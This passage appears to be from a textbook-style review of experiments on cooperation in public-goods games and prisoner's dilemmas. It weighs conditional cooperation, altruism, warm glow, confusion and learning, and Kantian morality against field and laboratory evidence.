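Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) compared experimental measures of conditional cooperation with the condition of forests that groups of Ethiopian villagers manage in common. Such a forest is a social dilemma because each user gains by taking more wood, but all suffer if the forest deteriorates. Groups with more conditional cooperators had better forest outcomes. Rustagi and Kosfeld (2015), also described by Fehr and Charness, studied the village leaders responsible for monitoring and punishing free riders, using a game in which the leaders could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person badly. Villages with prosocial leaders had significantly better forests.

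These correlations show that behaviour in a short experiment with money is related to behaviour in a dilemma that affects people's livelihoods, but they can't by themselves show that conditional cooperation saved the forests. Seeing their neighbours look after a forest for years may have made people more willing to reciprocate, and a third factor, such as good local institutions, could improve both the forest and the experimental results. In the study of leaders, Rustagi and Kosfeld checked carefully for reverse causation and omitted variables, and their results held, but no experimenter assigned conditional cooperators to some forests and free riders to others, the way Gächter and Thöni assigned people to groups.

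Field data can also show how cooperation changes over years instead of minutes. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually of five people, took out a loan together, and all its members lost access to further credit if the group did not repay in full. Each member therefore had an incentive to pay less than her share and let the others make up the difference. Unlike a player in the standard public-goods game, however, a borrower may gain by paying if her payment decides whether the group gets another loan.

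Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the scheduled amount paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month. It rose by 4.24 points at the start of the next loan, when staff reminded the members of their obligations, although the groups' membership was largely unchanged. After each restart, the decline was faster than before. The pattern resembles the laboratory restart effect that Andreoni reported in 1988, but with much larger stakes.

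Sabin and colleagues argue that the motivation to cooperate fades over time and that a restart renews it. In interviews, borrowers described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Learning does not explain the rebounds well, since people should not forget the incentives or their partners' characters whenever a new loan begins. Beliefs are harder to rule out. Staff reminded everyone in the group, so each member could reasonably expect the others to start paying again, and a conditional cooperator who expected this would pay too. The payment records do not include what borrowers expected from one another, whereas Fischbacher and Gächter collected participants' expectations in every round.

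## Unconditional altruism and warm glow

Most contributors to a public good give more when others do, but a few give regardless. Such giving could come from altruism (valuing other people's earnings), from concern for total surplus (valuing the group's combined earnings), or from the pleasure of giving, however much good the gift does. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) called this pleasure a *warm glow* and worked out its implications for charity and taxation.

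### What each motive predicts

In their simplest forms, the utility functions are:

- Altruism: U = π + a × (sum of the others' payoffs)
- Total surplus: U = (1 − λ)π + λ × (sum of everyone's payoffs)
- Warm glow: U = π + g × (own contribution)

The first two functions are equivalent. The total payoff includes the player's own, so the second function simplifies to π + λ × (sum of the others' payoffs), which is altruism with a = λ. Altruism and concern for the total differ only if the altruist's concern for others depends on how rich they are or how many people share a benefit.

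Warm glow is easier to distinguish from altruism, because an experimenter can set the cost of giving and the benefit to others separately, instead of changing both through m. The *internal return* is what a contributor gets back from each token, and the *external return* is what each other member gets. If a token is worth 5 cents when kept and the internal return is 4 cents, giving it costs 1 cent. In a pair, an altruist then needs an a of at least 0.5 to contribute when the external return is 2 cents, but only 0.083 when it is 12 cents. Someone who gives for the warm glow contributes in both cases if g is at least 1 cent, and in neither if it is less.

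### Separating the internal and external returns

*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) used this design with 32 American undergraduates. Each student divided 25 tokens in each of ten games without learning the results between games, and a die roll then determined which game counted. The table shows the average number of tokens contributed.

| Cost of giving a token | Group size | External return 2 cents | 4 cents | 6 cents | 12 cents |
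|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2 | 6.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| 1 cent | 4 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 14.3 | – |
| 3 cents | 2 | – | – | 7.7 | – |
| 3 cents | 4 | 4.9 | – | 10.5 | – |

In pairs, contributions more than doubled when the external return rose from 2 to 12 cents and the cost stayed at 1 cent. Larger groups also contributed more in three of the four comparisons. Warm glow explains neither result. Goeree and colleagues estimated a model that allowed for mistakes and found that a was 0.10, meaning that the average student would give up 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Adding warm glow to this model made no significant difference.

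Concern for the total doesn't fit perfectly either, because it implies that contributions should not depend on how many people share a given total benefit. When a token cost 3 cents to contribute, students contributed 7.7 tokens if each gave 6 cents to one person, but only 4.9 if each gave 2 cents to each of three people. Contributions were also lower with more recipients in the two similar comparisons at a cost of 1 cent. This may be why models that add up everyone's payoffs exaggerate the effect of group size.

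The altruism was weak. A person with an a of 0.10 who made no mistakes would contribute in only three of the ten games. Someone choosing at random would contribute 12.5 tokens on average, so the differences between games are much better evidence of altruism than the level of contributions. The individual estimates of a were positive for 23 students, with a maximum of 0.45, and negative for six. The other three students never contributed. In the standard game with four players and m = 0.4, a student would need an a of at least 0.5 to contribute, and none of them had one that high. At m = 0.75, the threshold is only 0.11, and 20 of them would contribute.

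Goeree and colleagues also fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to their data and estimated α, which measures resentment of people who earn more, at −0.22. The negative estimate means that the average student wanted those people to earn even more.

### Why another experiment found warm glow

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that warm-glow effects were small on average and varied between people, and they rejected altruism as an explanation.

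Their design, which Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) had already used in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, varied the cost of giving by changing what a token was worth to the person who kept it. Each contributed token paid each of the four group members V units, where V was 3, 6, 10 or 15. In each round, every player privately learned a new random value between 1 and 20 for the tokens he kept. A warm-glow giver contributes if this private value is no more than V + g. An altruist contributes if it is no more than V(1 + 3a), since three other people benefit.

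Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) compared the two rules in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*. They took g = 2.2 from Palfrey and Prisbrey's estimates and a = 0.067 from their own analysis of older experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams. The table shows the highest private value at which each person would contribute.

| Value of a contributed token to each member (V) | Warm glow, g = 2.2 | Altruism, a = 0.067 |
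|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 17 | 18 |

The rules lead to different choices in only four of the 80 combinations of V and private value, and the sacrifices are tiny. Anderson and colleagues therefore called the disagreement "more illusory than real". The same reasoning applies to the later estimate of 0.10, which would change at most six of the 80 choices.

Palfrey and Prisbrey kept the internal and external returns equal and the group size fixed, so their experiment was a good test of how people respond to the cost of giving but a poor test of whether they care about the benefit to others. Goeree and his co-authors varied that benefit sixfold while holding the cost constant, so they have better evidence on whether people care about it, although it comes from only 32 people.

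The choice of payoffs also affects whether altruism appears. In the older experiments, contributions at m = 0.3 rose from 6 to 23 to 58 percent as groups grew from 4 to 10 to 40. At m = 0.75 group size had no effect, and Anderson and colleagues found no sign of altruism when they analysed only those games. Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007) concluded in their survey of the field, *Altruism in Experiments*, that both altruism and warm glow probably matter.

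### Giving at different prices

If people care about others' payoffs, their generosity should respond consistently to its price. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) tested this with 176 economics students in a dictator game. Each student divided tokens with a stranger eight or eleven times, and a token was worth between one and four points to each of them.

When a token was worth one point to both the student and the stranger, the students gave away 14.6 out of 60 on average. They gave 19.4 when it was worth two points to the stranger and still one to the student, which is again evidence against pure warm glow. When a token was worth two points to the student and one to the stranger, they gave 12.7.

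The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) tests whether choices are consistent. A student who chooses division A when he could have had B should not choose B on another occasion when he could have had A with points to spare. The axiom also rules out longer cycles of this kind. If a student's choices satisfy it, a single utility function over the two payoffs can explain all of them. Only 18 students violated this or a closely related axiom, three of them seriously. Random choices would have produced violations in 78 percent of cases with eight decisions and 95 percent with eleven.

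Consistent students still wanted very different things. Andreoni and Miller sorted them by which of three simple rules came closest to their choices.

| Rule | Followed it exactly | Closest to it, including exact followers |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish: keep everything | 23% | 47% |
| Equalising: give both people the same payoff | 14% | 30% |
| Surplus-maximising: give tokens to whoever gets more from them | 6% | 22% |

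The students who chose equal payoffs might have been inequity-averse or concerned about the poorer person, since both motives lead to that choice here. In a further task, 34 of the students could reduce both people's earnings in the same proportion, which no altruist would do. Eight of them did so at least once, mostly when the other person was ahead.

The surplus-maximising students come closest to unconditional cooperators, because they will help anyone who gains more than they lose. Andreoni and Miller calculated that only this group would be willing to cooperate in their earlier 200-round prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. They predicted a cooperation rate between 6 and 22 percent, and the actual rate was 20 percent. Their predictions for public-goods games were close to first-round contributions but too high for the last round. So stable altruism can explain why people contribute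 at the start, but not why they contribute less later.

### Helping a known defector

The clearest test of unconditional cooperation is whether people help someone who has already refused to cooperate. In two of Schneider and Shields's sequential dilemmas, cooperating with a defector cost a player $1 and gave the defector $5. Altruists who value another person's dollar at 20 cents or more of their own (an a of at least 0.2) should cooperate in these games. Eleven of the 32 students in the experiment by Goeree and his co-authors had an a that high, but no more than 8 percent of Schneider and Shields's participants helped a known defector in any game.

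The samples differ and the individual estimates are imprecise, but the gap is large. It suggests that much of the altruism people show towards strangers disappears when those strangers behave selfishly. Contribution schedules also suggest this, since few people give a substantial amount regardless of what others do. Miettinen and co-authors classified 9 percent of their participants as unconditional cooperators.

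### What a few unconditional cooperators can do

Even a few unconditional cooperators could matter if other people respond to them. Suppose three perfect matchers all expect the others to contribute nothing. They contribute nothing themselves, which confirms their expectations. Now add a fourth player who contributes 20 tokens in every round. If the matchers revise their beliefs as in the earlier example, they will each contribute about 3 tokens in round two, 9 in round five and 14 in round ten.

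An unconditional contributor can also stop cooperation from collapsing. If someone who gives 20 tokens in every round replaces one of the four imperfect matchers in that example, the other three will settle at about 11 tokens rather than sinking towards zero. If 9 percent of people were this generous, 31 percent of random groups of four would contain at least one of them. But the generous member would have to keep giving even when others gave less, which few people do.

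In the reputation model, unconditional cooperators give selfish players no reason to cooperate, because a selfish player gains nothing from a good reputation with somebody who will cooperate anyway. Andreoni and colleagues report that about 20 percent of people had to be altruistic to explain cooperation in Andreoni and Miller's 1993 experiment with repeated games. These altruists must include people who stop cooperating after a defection.

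### How people respond to others' gifts

In the economic theory of charity, a pure altruist cares about how much a charity can do, not about who pays for it, so he gives less when others give more. Suppose he has $40 and always wants the charity to receive 40 percent of the total of his money and others' gifts. If others give $10, he wants the charity to have $20 and adds $10. If they give $20, he wants it to have $24 and adds only $4. If the extra $10 instead came from a tax on him, he would give nothing, reducing his gift by exactly the amount of the tax. Economists call this *complete crowding out*. Someone who gives only for the warm glow would not respond to others' gifts.

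Most experiments find that crowding out is substantial but incomplete. In an experiment that Andreoni published in 1993, forced contributions to a public good replaced 85 percent of voluntary ones according to Andreoni and colleagues, or 71.5 percent according to *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017). Incomplete crowding out suggests that people give out of both altruism and warm glow, but Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues showed that a single measurement can't reveal how much each contributes. They paired each participant with a child whose home had been damaged by fire, and told the participant how much a foundation was already giving for the child's books. Crowding out was nearly complete when the foundation gave little and clearly incomplete when it gave a lot, because another book does less good once a child has plenty, while the pleasure of giving it remains.

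In public-goods games, people contribute more when others contribute more. This pattern fits neither warm glow nor the charity model, which predicts that people give less when others give more. In *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, Croson compared the predictions of these theories in linear public-goods games and found strong support for reciprocity over the alternatives.

But rising schedules don't rule out every kind of altruism. Like someone concerned about the lowest payoff, an altruist who cares more about poorer people has a reason to help contributors. Goeree and colleagues also estimated a utility function with this property:

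U = (1 − k) × ln(own payoff) + k × ln(sum of the others' payoffs).

With four players, 20 tokens each and m = 0.4, a player with k = 0.6 exactly matches the others whenever they all contribute the same amount. A player with k = 0.55 gives nothing when the others give nothing, about 5 tokens when they each give 10, and about 13 when they each give 20. He looks like a typical conditional cooperator, although he cares only about payoffs and doesn't reciprocate. But few people seem to be this altruistic. A player needs a k above 0.45 to contribute anything in this game, even when everyone else contributes everything, and the average estimate of k was only 0.13.

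## Confusion, error and learning

On these estimates, hardly anyone is altruistic enough to contribute at m = 0.4, yet contributions in such games usually start near half the endowment. The strongest modern defence of self-interest as an explanation is that many contributors are trying to earn as much as they can but misread the rules or choose carelessly, and that they contribute less as they learn.

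The standard experiment makes it hard to rule out error as a cause of contributions. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, points out that when a selfish player's best choice is to contribute zero, every mistake is a contribution. Mistakes therefore look like generosity and don't cancel out. People also make mistakes that generosity can't explain. Anderson and colleagues note that when m is above 1, people still keep some of their tokens, even though contributing everything is best for the player and for everybody else.

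### Quantal response equilibrium

In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey built mistakes into an equilibrium theory. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best. In the most common version, the *logit* version, a player chooses option s with probability

P(s) = exp(U(s)/μ) / Σ exp(U(s′)/μ),

where U(s) is the expected utility of s and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter μ measures how prone he is to error. If μ is close to zero, he almost always chooses the best option, and if μ is very large, he chooses almost at random. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Expected utility depends on how often the other players choose each option, and in equilibrium everyone judges those frequencies correctly.

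In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who expects the other to cooperate with probability p earns pb − c on average by cooperating and pb by defecting. The difference is c whatever he believes, so the formula reduces to

P(cooperate) = 1/(1 + exp(c/μ)).

With c = 10 cents, a selfish player who makes random errors cooperates 12 percent of the time if μ is 5, 27 percent if μ is 10 and 45 percent if μ is 50. Since c/μ is positive, the probability of cooperating is always below one half. This limit led Capraro and Halpern to reject random error as an explanation. The benefit b also drops out of the formula, so errors by selfish players can't explain why cooperation rises with b.

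The limit applies only to players who know that defecting pays more but sometimes cooperate by mistake. People who wrongly believe that cooperating pays more could cooperate all the time.

Altruistic players can cooperate more than half the time. If a player values a cent for another person as much as *a* cents for himself, his net cost of cooperating falls from *c* to *c* − *ab*, and his cooperation rate passes one half when *a* exceeds *c*/*b*. With *a* = 0.3 and μ = 1.4*c*, he cooperates 43 percent of the time when *b*/*c* is 2 and 81 percent when it is 10.

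Anderson and colleagues applied the same idea to public goods. A selfish player who contributes x tokens loses (1 − m)x, so the probability of each contribution is proportional to exp(−(1 − m)x/μ). Small contributions are the most likely, and the average always lies between zero and half the endowment. For an altruist, the net loss per token contributed falls from 1 − m to 1 − m − am(N − 1). The table shows the model's average contributions with 20 tokens and μ = 10.

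| m | Group size | Selfish players | Altruists with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

Selfish players with this μ contribute 8 tokens at m = 0.4, as much as Fischbacher and Gächter's students contributed at first. They also contribute more when m is higher, because mistakes then cost less. But group size doesn't affect their contributions, and they can't contribute more than half their tokens on average, whereas Barcelo and Capraro's participants contributed 69 percent in groups of 40. Anderson and colleagues concluded that both errors and altruism are needed to explain the data. When they applied the model to the older experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams, they found significant amounts of each.

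A large estimate of μ doesn't prove that people are confused. Anderson and colleagues explain that the same formula describes both people who make mistakes and people who respond sensibly to preferences the economist can't observe. To find out how much of the error is misunderstanding, experimenters have to remove the social reasons for contributing and see how much people still contribute.

### Paying by rank

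Andreoni did this by making the players compete. His 120 participants played ten rounds in groups of five, with 60 tokens each, m = 0.5 and new groups every round. A third of them played the ordinary game. Another third earned money according to how their points ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but the group could no longer gain from cooperation because the total payment was fixed. The remaining third learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings. The table shows the percentage of the endowment contributed.

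| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56 | 48 | 27 | 44 |
| Ordinary pay, rank announced | 46 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Pay by rank | 33 | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Andreoni counted people who contributed anything at all. He assumed that those who did so when paid by rank were confused, and that the extra contributors who appeared when only the method of payment changed were kind. The remaining contributors, who appeared only when players were not told their rank, could have been either. He attributed between 33 and 57 percent of cooperation to confusion and the rest to kindness, which he summarised as about half each.

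The even split depends on counting people rather than tokens. In tokens, contributions under pay by rank were 28 percent of those in the ordinary game, and the method of payment accounted for another 23 percent. Contributions fell by almost half when players learned their rank, and the experiment doesn't show why. Learning their rank may have helped players understand the incentives, or it may have made helpful players competitive.

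Paying participants by rank can also exaggerate confusion, as Andreoni acknowledged. It complicates the instructions and counts any remaining generosity as error. One participant who gave everything away in the later rounds said he wanted to "give others a chance".

The best evidence for kindness is that many people still contributed at the end of the experiment, even though almost everyone understood which choice earned the most. In round ten, when they had no future partners to impress, 22 of the 40 people in the ordinary game contributed something. Only two of the 40 people in each condition failed a final test of whether they understood the payoffs.

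Confusion accounted for 81 percent of cooperation in round one but only 14 percent in round ten. The share due to kindness rose to 60 percent by round five and declined unevenly after that. Andreoni inferred that once people worked out the incentives, they tried to cooperate, then gave up when others didn't respond. But the conditions involved different people, so he didn't observe anyone going through these stages.

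### Playing with computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, instead replaced the other people with computers in one condition. Twenty students at the University of Arizona played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with m = 0.5. Another 32 each played with three computers. These students knew that their partners were computers and that their own choices would not affect the computers' contributions. Before each choice, they learned how much the computers would contribute in total. Nobody else could benefit when these students contributed, so Houser and Kurzban attributed all of their contributions to confusion.

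| Percentage of endowment contributed | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 62 | 51 | 52.8 |
| With computers | 46 | 14 | 28.6 |
| Difference | 16 | 37 | 24.2 |

By this measure, confusion accounted for 54 percent of contributions. Contributions to computers fell further than contributions to people, so Houser and Kurzban concluded that falling confusion could explain the whole decline.

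This conclusion requires confusion to be the same in both conditions. If it was, the part due to social motives more than doubled over ten rounds, although neither stable preferences nor frustrated kindness would make it grow. A simpler possibility is that people learned faster with computers. Houser and Kurzban say that the incentives may have been easier to see in that condition, which would make 54 percent an underestimate of confusion's share. The difference between conditions also includes more than social preferences, because the human groups stayed together and a selfish player could contribute to encourage the others. There were only five human groups, and their contributions declined unusually little.

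Contributions to computers can have causes other than confusion. Houser and Kurzban mention generosity towards the experimenter, a wish not to look greedy, and disbelief in the instructions. People may also be in the habit of matching others in everyday life and do the same with a machine without thinking, even if they know exactly which choice earns the most.

Experiments with computer partners pose a greater problem for the strategy method and the contribution schedules it produces. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, argue that people who appear fair-minded may simply misunderstand how to maximise their income. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that in their experiment and an earlier one by Ferraro and Vossler (2010), about half the participants were conditional cooperators towards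 computers, almost the same share as in the original Zurich experiment with people. The participants had answered control questions about the payoffs beforehand. Burton-Chellew and co-authors also found that conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

A schedule that rises with others' contributions is therefore not enough to show that someone wants to reward cooperation. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* states this objection in its title. A table with one line for each possible contribution by the others may suggest that the right answer varies from line to line. But even if similar shares of people match computers and other people, their motives may differ. Some could match other people because they want to and match computers because the form seems to call for it.

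### Hiding the game

Burton-Chellew and West (2013) hid the public good from participants. According to Live Science, participants in their "black-box" game knew only that they could put money into a box and would get some back based on a mathematical formula. They contributed about as much as participants in the standard game. In a third version that explained the payoffs in more detail, people contributed less than in the standard game.

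Social preferences could still explain contributions in the standard game, even though people contributed as much in the black box. The black box creates confusion but doesn't measure how much of it the standard game contains. Someone who knows nothing about the box has good reason to try different amounts, and purely random choices would average half the endowment. People in the standard game could contribute a similar amount for quite different reasons.

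The black box is more useful for studying how people learn. *Payoff-based learning* is trial and error. A player changes his contribution, then keeps moving it in the same direction if his earnings rise and reverses direction if they fall. He doesn't need to understand the game or care about anyone else.

Suppose each token in the common pool pays every player m tokens, and a player repeats a change in his contribution if his earnings rise and reverses it if they fall. When m is 0.4 and he cuts his contribution from 10 tokens to 5, he earns 3 tokens more if the others contribute as before, so he cuts again. If the others' total falls by 10 tokens at the same time, he loses 4 through the pool, ends up 1 token worse off, and wrongly concludes that the cut was a mistake. The others' total must fall by more than 7.5 tokens for him to make this mistake at m = 0.4, but a fall of 2 is enough at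 m = 0.75. Learning by this rule is therefore gradual, and slower when m is high.

According to PsyPost, Burton-Chellew and co-authors tested this rule on individual decisions and found that it helped to explain what people did in all three versions of the game. They also found that a rule in which players judged success by how much the others earned didn't help in any of them. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West later compared how quickly contributions fell in 237 published games and again favoured payoff-based learning over altruism.

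Payoff-based learning is hard to separate from conditional cooperation in ordinary games, because a player's earnings fall when the others contribute less, and he may be responding to either. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports an experiment that separately controlled whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see their groupmates' contributions. Contributions declined most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see the others' contributions.

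This result is hard to reconcile with the players fully understanding the game. A player who knows the rules and sees what everyone contributed can calculate his own earnings, so he should learn nothing new from seeing them on the screen. Displaying earnings may also have drawn attention to money, which would reduce contributions even among people who understood the game. More than half the participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible.

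*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), another experiment with limited information, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that confusion doesn't necessarily raise contributions, and that simple learning can't reproduce the pattern of decline usually attributed to conditional cooperators. One way to settle the matter is to measure trial and error on its own, as *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* did. Its participants unknowingly played a public-goods game for 16 or 40 rounds with virtual partners who contributed at random. Any difference between their behavior and behavior in a standard public-goods game must be due to something other than trial and error.

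Learning also does not seem to lead to full free riding. Anderson and colleagues note that some people usually keep contributing even after 60 rounds.

### The restart effect

When Andreoni announced an unexpected new series of rounds in 1988, contributions rose again. He took this as evidence against simple learning, since people who had learned that free riding earns more shouldn't forget it within a minute. The reputation model also has difficulty explaining the increase. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicts that only unselfish players will still cooperate in the last planned round. Anyone who defects in that round reveals that he is selfish, so he can't rebuild his reputation after a restart. Yet Andreoni, and later Croson in a replication, found strong restart effects both in groups that stayed together and in groups that changed every round.

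Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the restart effect. It disappeared when players couldn't see one another's cooperation, but remained when they knowingly played with computers programmed to copy human decisions. Burton-Chellew concluded that a mixture of self-interest and irrational beliefs about the payoffs can explain the effect without altruism. On this account, people contribute strategically when their groupmates can respond, and contributions to computers are a sign of confusion.

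The result with computers is strong evidence that a restart can raise contributions without any concern for others. The result with hidden contributions has more than one explanation, because strategic self-interest and conditional cooperation both predict that hiding contributions weakens the restart effect. A conditional cooperator contributes after a restart if he expects the others to do so. When nobody can see contributions, he may reason that the others have lost their main motive for starting again, and so contribute nothing himself. Measuring players' expectations before and after the restart would help to distinguish the two explanations. Pure altruism explains this result poorly, because the benefit to others is the same whether or not they can see who provided it.

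Confusion is a less plausible cause outside the laboratory. Sabin and colleagues studied borrowers in Sierra Leone whose repayments recovered at the start of a new loan, and this recovery grew larger over successive loans. It should have faded if the borrowers had been gradually learning the incentives. This is evidence against learning as the cause of the decline in repayments, but it doesn't show that the borrowers were altruistic, since repaying can be in their own interest.

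### Does better understanding end cooperation?

If people cooperate because they are confused, they should cooperate less when the game is explained better. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This had no significant effect on their schedules, their expectations of others or their contributions in a repeated game. The result suggests that ignorance of the best choice doesn't explain much of the cooperation, though it could still explain some.

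Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, combined better training with computer partners. Participants had to answer every practice question correctly before they could continue. They contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of free riders, conditional cooperators and other types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggested that people who still contributed when playing with computers were mainly following social norms, and concluded that experimenters can infer people's motives from their choices.

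Two groups of critics replied in the same journal within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, focused on how Wang and colleagues had measured understanding. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should contribute to maximise his own benefit if the others contribute 30, and only 2.5 to 4 percent failed to give the correct answer, zero. But Wang and colleagues had also used a question from a 2016 study by Burton-Chellew and co-authors, whether the most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, and 74 percent of players got this wrong.

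Guessing would get a yes-or-no question wrong only half the time, so most participants must have shared a mistaken belief or misread the question in the same way. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some thought their contribution could influence the others' choices within the round, which would give selfish people a reason to contribute. Someone with this belief could still correctly answer zero when told that the others contribute 30, because the question fixes those contributions in advance.

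Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between this misunderstanding and people's types, but with 72 participants they were unlikely to detect one. Strømland and colleagues cite a study by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström in which about 40 percent of 2,042 participants failed a question like the one Wang and colleagues preferred, even after passing a quiz. The mix of types in that study depended substantially on whether people had understood.

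Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they couldn't show that their training had reduced confusion. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study also contributed substantially to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström add that a player can misunderstand what is best for himself or what is best for the group. Someone who doesn't realise that contributions help the group may contribute too little, given his preferences.

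Wang and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. They argued that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation. That is sound advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't show how much confusion affected the many experiments that gave less training.

Asking people whether they understood is not a good substitute for testing them, because people who hold a wrong belief usually don't know it. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that only 2.8 percent of participants said they hadn't fully understood their task, and that excluding them didn't change the results. The same study provides better evidence against random choice, because contributions weren't spread evenly over the possible amounts. Contributions in its one-shot games also didn't rise with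 m. This unusual result is a problem for the logit model as well as for altruism.

### What confusion does to the estimates

Ignoring mistakes can make selfish people look very generous. At m = 0.4, the selfish players in the earlier table give 8 of their 20 tokens on average. An economist who assumed that nobody makes mistakes, and that people differ only in altruism, would conclude that 40 percent of them value another person's money at least half as much as their own, when in fact none of them do.

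Differences in giving between games are more reliable evidence of altruism than the level of giving in any one game. Goeree and colleagues estimated a μ of 19 cents in their ten games, which is a lot of error. With that μ, a selfish student would be less than four times as likely to keep all 25 tokens as to give them all away, even though giving them away would cost 25 cents. But if such errors depend only on a player's own earnings, they can't explain why people give more when a token is worth more to somebody else. That difference is evidence of altruism however noisy the choices are. A difference between giving to people and giving to computers is also evidence of altruism, provided that people understand both games equally well.

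That proviso doesn't always hold. Fosgaard and Wengström report that people's understanding changes considerably when the experimenter describes the same game as taking from a common pool instead of giving to it. They also cite Ferraro and Vossler's finding that people contribute less to computers when the instructions describe contributions as donations instead of investments. No one else benefits under either description, so altruism can't explain the difference. Some experimenters have concluded from decisions made under time pressure that people are intuitively cooperative, but Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, point out that time pressure may also confuse people.

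People who know the rules can still make mistakes. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) argues that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely and find it hard to weigh their own gain against someone else's, so differences in their behaviour need not reflect different preferences. It cites Bao and Pei, who found that people who are less confident that they have made the best choice, and so have more *cognitive uncertainty*, contribute more to public goods.

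The evidence fits a mixture of confusion and social preferences better than either alone. Confusion can account for a large part of early contributions and some of their decline, but not for the contributions of people who pass tests of understanding, or for well-trained participants contributing more when playing with people than with computers. It casts the most doubt on estimates of how many people are conditional cooperators. About half of participants match the contributions of computers, so the 50 to 80 percent who choose to contribute more as others do in ordinary experiments probably include many who have no wish to reward anyone.

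## Testing the models against each other and across games

If confusion explains only part of the cooperation in these games, social preferences should explain much of the rest, but several models of these preferences fit the same choices. A good model should fit better than the others without simply allowing more kinds of behaviour, because a model that allows every choice predicts nothing. A good model should also work for the same person in different games. If a dislike of inequality makes someone reject a low offer in an ultimatum game, the α and β that explain the rejection should help to predict what she contributes to a public good. Comparing the averages of different groups of people can't test this.

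### Kantian morality

In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull added another motive to the list. They proposed that people care partly about what would happen if everyone acted as they do, much as Immanuel Kant thought people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Their argument was evolutionary: in their theory, natural selection favours people who combine self-interest with this kind of morality. A Kantian player's utility is

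U = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player acted the same way,

where κ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose he expects the other player in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate with probability p. His utility is then

- (1 − κ)(pb − c) + κ(b − c) if he cooperates
- (1 − κ)pb if he defects.

The difference is κb − c, so he cooperates if κ ≥ c/b. With b = 30 and c = 10, he needs a κ of at least one third. His belief p drops out because cooperating costs him c whatever the other player does. He gives some weight to an imaginary outcome but, unlike a translucent player, doesn't think his choice affects the other player's.

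An altruist follows the same rule, with a in place of κ. The two motives also have the same threshold in the public-goods game, (1 − m)/(m(N − 1)), which is 0.5 for four players and m = 0.4. When everyone chooses at the same time, players' choices in either game therefore cannot show whether they are Kantians or altruists.

Altruists and Kantians behave differently when one player moves first. Suppose each player is equally likely to be given either role, so a strategy must cover both. A Kantian who would cooperate as first mover imagines a world in which all first movers cooperate. Players there earn b − c each if everyone returns cooperation, but on average only half as much if nobody does, so he returns cooperation if κ is at least c/b. He defects on defectors because nobody in his imagined world defects first, so a plan to help them would bring no benefit there. An altruist would help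 a defector as readily as a cooperator. Kantian morality thus produces conditional cooperation without any wish to reward cooperators or reduce inequality.

### Six models in one game

In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compared this model with five others. In 2003 they had 96 students in Zurich play a sequential dilemma once. Two cooperators earned 30 units each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player cooperated, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 5. Every student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. They then guessed how often second movers would cooperate after each first move, and earned more for accurate guesses.

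| Reply as second mover | Share of students | Cooperated as first mover | Expected cooperation after cooperating | Expected cooperation after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 47% | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| Cooperates only with cooperators | 38% | 92% | 67% | 12% |
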